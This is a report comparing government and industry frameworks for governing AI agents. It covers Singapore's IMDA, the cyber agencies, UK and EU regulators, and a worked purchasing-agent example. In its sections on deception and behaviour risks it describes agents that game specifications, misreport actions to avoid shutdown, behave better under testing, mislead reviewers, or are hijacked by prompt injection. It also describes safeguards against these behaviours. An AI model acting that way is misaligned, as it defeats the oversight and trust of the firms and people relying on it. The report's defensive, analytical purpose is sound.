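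IMDA reserves human approval for four situations: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice the typical length) and limits that users set for themselves. It does not rely on constant approval because agents act faster than people can check them, and a steady stream of requests encourages automation bias. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. If no one is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

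The checks on reviewers that IMDA added in version 1.5 are hard to interpret, because a low override rate may result from careless reviewing or from a good agent. A firm could learn more by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong, though this isn't among IMDA's examples.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different approval rules for different types of action. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a system command can be permanent for a project or command. For a complex command, the user sees both the command and a plain-language explanation. Showing both partly addresses Microsoft's concern that an agent's own description of an action can mislead the person approving it.

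### Controls, tests and users

The third dimension covers engineering. IMDA prefers fixed limits but accepts that a model may be better at detecting things that are hard to define by rule, such as harmful content. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, takes fixed limits furthest in its payroll agent. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank account numbers, so prompt injection can't make it reveal those details. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent can use and the most it can transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

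Testing has to cover the whole task, because an agent can reach an acceptable result by unacceptable steps. IMDA recommends repeating tests, varying the data and testing agents together as well as alone. Google and three Singapore agencies tried out agents that operate a computer through its screen, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, this agent included irrelevant personal details in the application. Logs of an agent's reasoning help to locate such faults, and here they showed that the agent sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use all the information it had.

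Testing cannot cover every situation, so IMDA recommends a gradual launch with continuous monitoring. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools before it began to include other agencies. Later changes also need review, because replacing the underlying model can alter an agent's behaviour even if its instructions stay the same.

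Most of the duties in the fourth dimension, "Enable end-user responsibility", belong to the organisation, despite the title. It should tell customers who deal with its agent that it is an agent, what it can do, how the organisation uses their data and whom to contact about a problem. It should also train employees who work with agents in how agents fail, and help them keep their own skills, because a firm whose junior buyers have never placed an order will struggle when the purchasing agent breaks down. These measures help people who use or talk to an agent, but they would do little for a supplier whose offer the purchasing agent rejects without replying.

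### OpenClaw, taken through all four dimensions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It launched with limited security controls. In May 2026 IMDA released a case study on deploying it responsibly, which draws on the experience of GovTech, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, the transport company Grab, Microsoft and others.

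1. To bound the risks, organisations should keep OpenClaw as supplied away from critical systems, sensitive data and financial transactions. They should not install it on anyone's main work or personal device if that device holds sensitive data. Several agents with narrow roles are safer than one with access to everything.
2. To keep people accountable, they should match the agent's autonomy to the sensitivity of the task. They should also build approval into the system where possible, because the agent may "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.
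3. For technical control, they should tighten the permissive default settings, try forbidden actions to check that the limits hold, log everything and avoid leaving the agent alone for long.
4. Employees should learn how careless use can cause harm.

An organisation that followed this advice would use OpenClaw for little beyond low-risk work, so a framework that promotes adoption can still lead to restrictive advice. But the case study consists of recommendations, and IMDA reports no results from an organisation that followed all of them.

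### What changed from version 1.0

More than 60 companies gave feedback that shaped version 1.5, and several of them sell agents or the tools around them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main changes include treating controls and logs as core parts of an agent and separating platform providers from system providers. IMDA also explained how to choose between types of control and added advice on reviewing changes and on the loss of staff skills. The January text also lacks the Dayos and OpenClaw cases.

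*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a briefing from another law firm, Rajah & Tann, calls the update a significant step forward. The firm discloses that one of its lawyers contributed some of the additions, so its assessment isn't independent.

The most important addition covers systemic and multi-agent risks. Agents' speed makes their mistakes harder to stop, and one error can grow as later steps build on it. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock. An organisation may also create so many agents that nobody keeps track of them, a problem called "agent sprawl".

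IMDA then describes the same three failures as Hammond and colleagues: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In its example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks the refunds. Its example of collusion involves software that sets prices for competing firms, as does one of Hammond and colleagues' examples.

The remedies suit the refund case much better than the pricing case. A firm can make its own agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, restrict their shared memory and test them together. It can't do this with a competitor's agent, and it has little reason to try if it profits from higher prices. Unlike most harms in the framework, collusion might benefit the firms that the framework mainly addresses, so preventing it probably falls to a competition authority.

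Version 1.5 was apparently still the current text in early November 2026. In October IMDA supplemented it with a starter kit for testing agents in four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. AsiaOne reports that a related programme accredited its first five testing firms at the same time. The framework's acknowledgements list four of them.

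The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released guidelines on managing AI risk for the financial sector in October, according to The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?*. AsiaOne reports that MAS is also working with banks and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. Stronger obligations could follow outside finance. The Business Times reports that the minister, Josephine Teo, named tighter regulatory oversight as one possible safeguard where the potential harm is greater.

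### The sources IMDA cites

IMDA cites sources in footnotes and in a long reading list. They fall into these groups:

- Academic and nonprofit work includes the International AI Safety Report, an article on pricing algorithms by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, a study of generative AI at work in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the levels of autonomy of Feng and colleagues, from which IMDA takes its scale of human involvement. The Gradient Institute supplies much of the account of multi-agent risk, and the Partnership on AI contributes work on detecting failures.
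- Technology companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Salesforce's competitor Zendesk, and LangChain.
- Consultancies include McKinsey, BCG, Bain, EY, Deloitte and PwC.
- Security and standards bodies include OWASP, the OpenID Foundation and the Cloud Security Alliance.
- Public bodies are mainly GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, and the World Economic Forum provides the distinction between action-space and autonomy.

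Most of the reading list comes from companies and consultancies. It omits the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's white paper and Google DeepMind's paper on assistants, but includes Google's short security paper by Díaz and colleagues and OpenAI's practical guides for people who build agents. IMDA evidently looked for advice that a deployer could apply, so the document is a poor guide to what researchers in general worry about.

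### GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework

For detailed controls, IMDA refers organisations to two other Singapore documents, including GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo and colleagues abbreviate to ARC. Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their scoring system, so a comparison should spell out both names.

Khoo and colleagues begin with what an agent can do, such as run code, make payments or search the internet. They think this is easier to manage than a list of tools, because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. It is also easier for people without technical training to understand. They add the agent's components and the design of the whole system, and then build each risk from three parts:

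- an element, meaning a capability, a component or a feature of the design;
- a way of failing, which is either a failure of the agent itself, manipulation from outside or a malfunction in a tool;
- a resulting hazard, from a list of four security hazards, such as stolen data, and five safety hazards, such as discriminatory content.

For example, an agent that searches the internet (element) may read a malicious website that hijacks it (failure), which can lead to any of the hazards. Suggested controls include screening what the agent reads and using structured search services instead of copying whole web pages.

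An organisation keeps these risks in a register and scores each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It then sets a minimum for each score and adds controls for the risks that reach both. In a worked example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, only 10 remain, and they require 17 controls. A hypothetical agent that builds web apps has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain, partly because its owner accepts less risk.

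This gives a developer a manageable task, which IMDA's general factors don't. Its weakness is that it sets separate minimums for impact and likelihood, so a disaster that scores 5 for impact but 2 for likelihood would be excluded in both examples. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks supported by research or industry cases, which would exclude many of the harms that Google DeepMind's researchers could only conjecture. An organisation with a lot to lose should keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

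### The Cyber Security Agency's addendum

The other document is the Cyber Security Agency's draft *Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, which supplements the agency's guidelines on securing AI systems. Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI prepare for post quantum era* says the addendum gives system owners practical controls and a way to map workflows and find the points an attacker could exploit. The public consultation ran until 31 December 2025, but IMDA still cited the draft in version 1.5.

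IMDA adapts its account of familiar risks from the addendum and refers readers to it for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might compromise a system, and taint tracing. In taint tracing, a security team follows untrusted data through the system. For the purchasing agent, the team would start with a supplier's email and trace everything it can influence, from the agent's memory to the order form. If the email's contents can reach a payment without a check, the team has found a weakness.

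The two agencies' methods suit different people. Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling highly complex for developers without security training, which is one reason they argue for starting with capabilities. A firm with a security team would do better to use both methods, because a list of capabilities doesn't show how an attack moves from one capability to the next.

### Deception and loss of control

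Version 1.5 of the framework covers agents that make mistakes, get hijacked or behave unpredictably in groups, but not agents that deliberately mislead the people in charge. It does not use the terms "deception" or "loss of control". IMDA comes closest to deception when it warns that an agent's stated reasoning may be unfaithful. It uses "misalignment" only for an agent that misunderstands what the user meant.

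The omission affects some safeguards more than others. An agent trying to mislead its reviewer could write a reassuring approval request or a false summary of its plan. It would have more trouble getting around access controls or hiding its actions from logs it can't edit, both of which IMDA recommends for other reasons.

Singapore's framework covers loss of control only through shutdown. IMDA advises organisations to prepare to terminate an agent after a "catastrophic agentic malfunction or compromise" and to have a fallback. The framework doesn't consider an agent that resists being stopped, and it doesn't cover deception.

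Singapore's officials do know about these risks. Khoo and colleagues name misalignment among the causes of agent failure and cite research on containing AI systems that work against their operators. Teo spoke of systems malfunctioning and humans losing control in the speech that Computer Weekly reports alongside the addendum. IMDA may have left the subject out because a firm that rents an agent can't retrain its model, though the firm could still ask the model's developer for evidence from deception tests.

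## Guidance from cyber agencies and other governments

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* does mention deception. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published it at the start of May 2026, about three weeks before Singapore's version 1.5. Their advice is also more cautious than Singapore's. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Data protection, consumer and financial regulators published their own positions on agents during 2026. Each concentrated on the harms that its laws let it act on, so the differences among them often reflect their legal powers more than disagreement about agents.

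### Five classes of risk

The agencies write for organisations that design, build, sell or run agents based on large language models. They distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems by four features that closely match Chan and colleagues' characteristics of agency, although the agencies' reading list doesn't include that paper. The agencies then discuss stolen credentials, leaked data and deleted records, whereas Chan and colleagues discussed rising rents and the loss of collective control.

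They sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks come from access that is too broad or too easy to steal. One example is a calendar agent that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only its user's. An attacker can also impersonate an agent if several agents share a secret key that never changes.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices that builders make before launch. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a permission that should have lapsed.
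- Behaviour risks are the ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system strains. Some of them then produce invented results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises its neighbour.
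- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why something happened. If several agents each handle part of a payment, scattered logs may not show which one made the mistake.

The scenario for behaviour risks involves an agent that installs security updates. To make its job easier, the organisation lets it write anywhere in the file system. An insider then asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. The security team loses records it would need to trace an intruder.

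Narrower permissions would have prevented this scenario, so it could also illustrate privilege risks, and the missing logs make it an accountability problem too. A single incident is likely to fall into several of these classes, and the number of classes doesn't indicate its severity. The classes are more useful as prompts for a security team than as categories for counting incidents.

### Agents that cheat or deceive

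The behaviour class includes specification gaming, as with the agent that switches off security updates to maximise uptime. The agencies recommend looking for it in training and testing, by setting security constraints alongside performance goals. A firm that rents its purchasing agent can't do this, but it can follow two of their other recommendations by giving the agent an explicit list of prohibited actions and comparing its current objectives with the approved ones before the agent acts.

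The agencies state that some AI systems have shown they can give false information or hide their abilities and intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or fail to report a security flaw it found. It might also behave better during a test than in use. The agencies cite no experiment for these claims, so their guidance is good evidence that governments take deception seriously, but not of how often it happens.

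Several safeguards in the agencies' guidance would work against a deceptive agent because they don't depend on its honesty. Monitoring tools can flag a gap between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and independent systems can check its reports against the logs. The agent should not be able to write to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Anthropic's practice of training its models to pause when a request is ambiguous helps with honest mistakes, but a deceptive agent would have no reason to pause.

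The agencies also suggest having agents check one another's work. This has the same weakness as the automatic monitoring in OpenAI's white paper, because one malicious email might fool every agent that reads it.

### How strict the advice really is

Read literally, the low-risk rule would let the purchasing agent compare quotes but probably not place orders, because orders involve the firm's money and contracts. The rest of the text is less strict. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. They explain how to control high-stakes actions by requiring agreement from several agents as well as a person's approval. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow.

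The most plausible reading of the guidance is that only low-risk tasks are suitable for agents for now. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may misbehave and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

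The partners' announcements leave out the rule, which is the strictest advice in the document. CISA mentions limits on autonomy and access, and the NSA mentions deploying agents incrementally.

The advice isn't binding, and the agencies disclaim liability for any loss that results from relying on it. They give developers, vendors and operators separate technical recommendations, which many frameworks don't do, but they don't decide who should bear a loss. They advise organisations to "clearly assign responsibility" for errors and let them choose the responsible party.

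On 22 June, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The statement is mainly about attackers and is not a new version of the May guidance.

### One customer service agent, several regulators

To illustrate design and configuration risks, the agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. An attacker breaks into a third-party scheduling tool, gets the agent to use functions it should no longer have access to, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Better separation between the agents would have limited the damage.

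The same agent could harm customers without any attacker. It might refuse refunds that customers are legally owed, which would concern a consumer regulator, or keep account details that a customer has asked the company to erase, which would concern a data protection authority. If the company later let it arrange credit, a financial regulator might ask whether the company had permission to do so. Each regulator could examine the agent thoroughly and still miss the problems that concern the others.

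### Data protection authorities

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the French AI and Digital Council (CIANum), focuses on the risk that people will lose control of their personal data. This could happen even without a leak, because an agent works better the more it knows about its user.

The note describes two places where an agent keeps information. Its context holds the instructions and exchanges for one task, and the system deletes it when the task ends. Its memory persists between tasks and may hold facts about the user. In a system with several agents, each may have its own memory, so a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with the system may have no easy way to tell whether any agent's memory still holds the file's contents.

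AI agents strain several principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Organisations must collect data for specific purposes, but they often build agents to do almost anything. They must process only the data they need, but an agent with access to someone's inbox can read all of it to answer a question about one message. People have a right to correct or erase their data, but they may not know which agent collected it or which company to ask.

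Human approval may not be enough to satisfy the law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. CNIL and CIANum cite the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on credit scores, for the view that a person's involvement counts only if it has a real influence on the outcome. An employee who clicks "approve" on everything would not meet that test, so automation bias would be a legal problem for the company as well as a safety problem. Article 22 might even apply to a purchasing agent that turned down a self-employed supplier who depended on the contract.

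Many of the remedies resemble those of the cyber agencies, including sealed environments, human approval for critical actions and an emergency stop. The most distinctive ones concern memory. CNIL and CIANum suggest giving each agent a separate, limited memory whose entries expire after a set time, and keeping different uses in different sessions. They also want users to see, for every task, which data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order.

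The cyber agencies want organisations to log prompts, memory interactions and internal reasoning, which could create a privacy problem because the logs would contain a good deal of personal information. Security staff will want to keep the logs for a long time in case they have to investigate an attack, but the GDPR requires a limited retention period. Neither the agencies' guidance nor the GDPR sets a specific period, so a company that follows both will have to choose one and justify it.

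The note is addressed to the whole industry, but it also asks the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate, to consider recommendations for those who develop or deploy agents. According to Inside Global Tech, it came out on 20 July 2026 and is exploratory rather than a definitive statement of expectations. The underlying GDPR is binding, and it already applies to agents because it covers the processing of personal data by any software.

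The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has similar concerns under British data protection law. Its January 2026 report on agents lists risks such as overly broad purposes, unintended inferences about sensitive matters like health, and uncertainty about which company in the supply chain is responsible. The report found that a system's design affects how the law applies to it. An agent connected to databases it doesn't need creates a legal risk before anything has gone wrong. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that the report was not guidance.

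In October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. It also confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance.

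*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) sets out the ICO's position as of late November. Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, expects companies to build privacy into consumer agents from the start. He also draws attention to people who never chose to use an agent, for example when someone's assistant goes through their contacts to send invitations. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. Until then, companies have to work out for themselves how existing law applies to some of the harder cases.

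### Consumer, competition and financial regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law in the UK. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) states that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate affected customers.

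This is a clearer answer than OpenAI's white paper gives, though to a narrower question. If a retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can hold the retailer responsible without having to find out whether the retailer, the software company or the model developer made the mistake. The CMA advises businesses to raise compliance with suppliers when they buy an agent, but the retailer may still have to argue with its suppliers about who ultimately pays.

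The rest of the guidance concerns training, monitoring and correcting agents. In one example, an agent handling refunds repeatedly overlooks the company's extended returns period. The CMA says someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers and fix the instructions quickly. The CMA also tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted assistants to identify themselves as AI every time, a rule that is simpler to check.

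*CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a briefing by the law firm RPC, notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The fines it mentions come from consumer law, so a business could incur them without ever reading the guidance.

A longer research paper, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that an agent working for consumers may not be a "faithful servant". The agent might steer people towards products that earn somebody more money but suit them less, and the more it knows about them, the harder this would be to notice. Gabriel and colleagues described the same conflict, in which the developer gains at the user's expense, but could only recommend that developers avoid it. According to the CMA, an agent that steers or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is probably already breaking the law.

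The CMA's remit also covers collusion between competing firms' pricing agents, which Singapore's framework named but could do little about. The CMA says businesses are responsible for the prices their systems set, but its step-by-step guidance covers consumer law and refers businesses to separate blog posts on collusion. The paper also warns that consumers could become tied to one provider if they can't take their data or their agent's memory elsewhere.

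The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services in the UK. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond informing people and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies may need authorisation for these activities, even if they call themselves technology providers. The FCA also asks banks and other firms to prepare for customers who send an agent to act for them. A firm would need to know that it is dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

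### What happened when Meta launched Muse

These three regulators and Ofcom, which covers communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's March 2026 paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, says regulation should enable innovation, a more encouraging starting point than the cyber agencies chose. It also gives examples of agents colluding or stealing credentials in simulations. The DRCF says the paper should not be taken as a sign of current or future policy, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*.

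On 30 October the four regulators followed up with a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, according to the CMA. On 16 November they wrote to ministers. The regulators expect companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess an agent whenever it changes.

Eight days later Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes the regulators' responses. Meta had amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA, and it agreed with the ICO to a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting. The FCA stated that the need for authorisation depends on what an agent actually does.

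It is too early to say whether this works. Changing terms and conditions is fairly easy, and the CMA's chief executive told reporters that the regulator still had to examine how Muse works in practice (LBC, *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). The reporting scheme is voluntary, but the data protection law behind it is binding.

Muse also illustrates why one assessment at launch isn't enough. Legal 500's example is an assistant that starts by explaining a household's spending and later recommends loans. Its purpose still looks the same to the user, but its provider may have become a credit broker. Similarly, access to an inbox gives an assistant the personal data of everyone who has written to the user.

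The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent on a streaming service that commits fraud with someone's personal data, which would involve all four regulators. The UK's cyber agency, which helped write the joint guidance, isn't a member of the forum. A company that follows only the forum's advice should therefore look elsewhere for details on prompt injection.

### Where the EU's AI Act reaches agents

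There is little dispute that the GDPR and British consumer law apply to agents, because legislators wrote them for businesses in general. EU legislators wrote the AI Act for AI systems, but without agents specifically in mind. CNIL and CIANum report that it neither defines agentic AI nor contains rules specific to agents. They still regard its application to agents as settled, and cite a European Commission question-and-answer page. Such a page can explain how the Commission reads the Act, but it can't add duties, and a court could read the Act differently.

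The EU AI Act regulates AI much as other laws regulate product safety, with stricter duties for riskier uses. This suits software with one purpose, but a general-purpose agent could both rank job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, and buy cardboard boxes, which is probably not high-risk. If a firm gives an agent a new, high-risk task, it may be unclear whether that firm or the company that built the agent has to meet the stricter duties. CNIL and CIANum mention scholars who want the Act to cover agents explicitly.

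The Act also has no rules on compensation. The EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, after governments and others failed to agree. In France, someone harmed by an agent would have to rely on ordinary rules about fault, contracts and responsibility for things, or on the EU's revised rules for defective products. The Act's duties might help a court work out what each company should have done.

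CNIL and CIANum expected the AI Act to apply in full in 2027, but the National Law Review reported later in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Data Protection Board and the Commission are drafting guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which CNIL and CIANum expected by the end of 2026.

### Standards that other agencies borrow

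Some documents are applied to agents only because another body recommends them. The six cyber agencies tell organisations to align their controls for agents with *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 publication from NIST, the American standards institute. A zero-trust system checks every request, even those from inside the network. Checking every request is sensible for agents, because a malicious email could hijack one after it logs in. The agencies' reading list also includes NIST's voluntary 2023 AI risk management framework, which is meant for all kinds of AI systems.

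Neither NIST document sets out a position on AI agents. Anyone comparing the frameworks should list both as general standards and check NIST's more recent work for the American view.

The bodies in the table below all belong to the EU or a Five Eyes country, so their agreement doesn't show what governments in general think. A worldwide comparison would also need to include China's rules.

| Body | Latest position | Central worry | Addressee | Force |
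|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | Guidance, 30 April or 1 May 2026 | Agents that attackers control or that misbehave | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | Advice |
| CNIL and CIANum, France | Note, 20 July 2026 | Loss of control over personal data | Developers, deployers and other regulators | Exploratory; the GDPR is binding |
| ICO, UK | Statement, 24 November 2026; guidance due in spring 2027 | Misuse of personal data, including that of bystanders | Organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents | Expectations; data protection law is binding |
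| CMA, UK | Guidance, 9 March 2026 | Agents that mislead or steer customers | Businesses that deal with consumers | Advice; consumer law is binding |
| FCA, UK | Statement, 24 November 2026 | Agents that handle money without authorisation | Financial firms and technology providers | Expectations; financial regulation is binding |
| European Commission | Question-and-answer page, cited in July 2026 | Unsafe AI products, according to risk | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Explanation; the AI Act is binding but reaches agents by interpretation |
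| NIST, United States | General standards of 2020 and 2023 | Weak security and poorly managed AI risks | Organisations of any kind | Voluntary |

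## Where the frameworks agree, tried on one agent

A manufacturing firm would find much the same advice in OpenAI's white paper, Singapore's framework and the cyber agencies' guidance. The firm should give its purchasing agent narrow access, have a person approve anything the agent can't undo, log and monitor what it does, be able to stop it, and make sure that a human answers for the results. How much this agreement supports the advice depends on whether the firm would end up doing the same things under each document, and on whether the company and the two groups of government agencies reached their advice separately.

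### Which definition notices a change

All the definitions cover the purchasing agent, so comparing their wording reveals little. It is more useful to change one thing about the agent at a time and see which definition reflects the change.

| Change to the agent | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm drops its fixed procedure and tells the agent to use its judgement | Underspecification rises | No component changes | Autonomy rises | The objective is less specified |
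| An employee must approve every order | Directness of impact falls | No component changes | Autonomy falls | The agent acts less autonomously |
| The firm removes the ordering tool | Directness of impact falls | Goal and environmental complexity fall a little | Action-space shrinks | The agent has fewer tools and privileges |
| A new model makes fewer mistakes | Nothing changes | Independent execution rises | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

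OpenAI's column differs from the others because Shavit and colleagues measure what a system can achieve. A better model makes the agent more capable, but it stays just as capable when an employee has to approve every order. Their definition is therefore good for predicting which jobs firms will give to agents next, but poor for checking whether a safeguard has reduced risk.

Chan and colleagues put approval and the missing tool under the same heading, since in both cases a person stands between the agent and the supplier. IMDA treats approval as a matter of autonomy and the missing tool as a matter of action-space. This distinction makes its definition the best of the four for choosing remedies, because a hurried employee can still approve a bad order. However, neither term covers how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that orders this week's boxes could look identical to one that commits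 the firm to a year of purchases, unless the firm also works through IMDA's separate list of risk factors.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents as "accomplishing underspecified objectives, acting autonomously, following goal-directed behaviours and creating long-term plans". These are Chan and colleagues' four characteristics in their original order, except that autonomy replaces directness of impact, the characteristic Chan and colleagues say it corresponds to most closely. The bigger difference is that Chan and colleagues treat the characteristics as matters of degree that could apply to any algorithm, while the agencies use them to tell agents apart from ordinary language-model systems.

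### Six shared remedies and who carries them out

The frameworks use different names for the same parties, so the names have to be matched before the parties' duties can be compared. IMDA's "deployer" is the manufacturing firm, which OpenAI would call the user. In the cyber agencies' terms, the "developer" builds agents, so in the purchasing case it is usually the software company, which is also the "vendor". A few of the developer's duties, such as training the agent in simulated environments, would fall partly to the AI company that made the model. The "operator" is usually the manufacturing firm. In the table below, "user firm" means the manufacturing firm.

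| Remedy | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Mainly the system deployer; the model developer and user can add limits | User firm, which should look elsewhere or narrow the use if a product lacks the controls | System deployer designs it in; system deployer and user firm maintain it |
| Approval for irreversible acts | System deployer builds it; user decides each request | User firm picks the checkpoints; individual users may add their own | Designers or operators decide which acts need it, never the agent |
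| Logging | System deployer | User firm, which asks its supplier for logs | System deployer builds it in; both keep the logs |
| Monitoring | System deployer or user | User firm | System deployer and user firm |
| A way to stop the agent | System deployer, with the compute provider as a backup | User firm | System deployer builds in interruption; both set the agent to stop when unsure |
| A human who answers | At least one person or legal entity, not named in advance | User firm, which settles its suppliers' duties by contract | Whomever the organisation names |

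The frameworks agree much more on what to do than on who should do it. This could leave an agent with no cap on the value of each order. A software company relying on Singapore's framework could expect its customer to set the cap, while a customer relying on OpenAI's white paper could expect the software company to set it. Both would have read their documents correctly.

Part of the difference comes from the intended readers, since IMDA writes mainly for organisations that put agents to work. But the duties also divide naturally, because only the software company can build a cap into the ordering tool and only the firm knows what a normal order costs. The better rule is that the system deployer builds each control and the user sets its value. The cyber agencies come closest to this rule. Whichever document the firm prefers, its contract should name the party responsible for each row of the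 table.

The two remaining main documents share only some of this list, and neither sets separate duties for a firm that rents an agent.

### A month of orders

Suppose the firm needs 1,000 orders a month and the agent can prepare all of them. Each order takes 20 steps, such as reading a quote, checking the stock or filling in an address. The agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. These figures are invented, as are the review times and catch rates below. The chance that an order has no mistakes is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so about 95 orders a month would contain a mistake.

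The firm then uses the 60/30/10 split that the software company Dayos chose for its own IT requests. The agent places 600 orders by itself, an employee approves another 300, and people handle the last 100 without the agent. Each approval takes three minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the orders they review.

| Arrangement | Orders the agent prepares | Orders with an error | Errors left after review | Review time |
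|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic orders | 600 | 57 | 57 | None |
| Approved orders | 300 | 29 | 6 | 15 hours |
| Both tiers together | 900 | 86 | 63 | 15 hours |
| Reviewing every order instead | 1,000 | 95 | 19 | 50 hours |

The tiers save 35 hours of reviewing but let 44 more errors through, not counting any mistakes people make in their own 100 orders. The time people spend on those orders also reduces the saving. If each one takes an employee more than 21 minutes, the firm would spend less time overall by having the agent prepare every order and people review them all.

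Even if bored reviewers caught only about a third of the errors, checking every order would leave about as many as the tiers do, so the argument for tiers depends on what a mistake costs. Reviewing the 600 routine orders would take 30 hours and catch about 46 errors, or roughly 40 minutes per error. That is worth doing if a wrong order takes longer than that to put right, but not if an employee can cancel it with one email. The firm should therefore sort its orders by the cost of a mistake. Dayos sorted its requests in a similar way, but its percentages describe IT work, and a firm that buys machine parts might have far fewer orders that are safe to automate.

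A more reliable agent makes review harder to justify. At 99.9% per step, only about 2% of orders would contain an error, and reviewers would spend more than three hours for each bad order they caught. People who almost never find a mistake also tend to stop looking.

The 9.5% may be too high because agents can sometimes correct themselves. Cyber Sierra, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Two automatic checks score each draft, the agent revises it, and the system ends the run if the draft still fails after three rounds. A purchasing system could check and revise orders the same way and pass any that still fail to an employee.

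The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. IMDA warns that an invented stock figure can spread through later steps. If the agent keeps the figure in its memory, that one error could spoil fifty orders in an afternoon. The firm might then have several months with few errors and one with hundreds. Reviewers who check one order at a time might not notice that all fifty rely on the same false number.

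The figures also don't cover attacks. A supplier's email might hijack the agent and make it change the bank details on every later order, and the employees who approve orders would see only a third of those orders.

### What each document would change

Shavit and colleagues would forbid little outright. Their clearest example of a decision too important to delegate is a large, irreversible financial transaction, so the most expensive orders would go to an employee. They also think actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The firm would therefore need a way to cancel the 600 automatic orders.

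Their paper leaves open whether a user should always have to approve some acts, such as forming a contract. An order normally creates a contract, so if contracts always had to be approved, all 600 automatic orders would need the user's approval, and the reviewing time would rise from 15 hours to 45.

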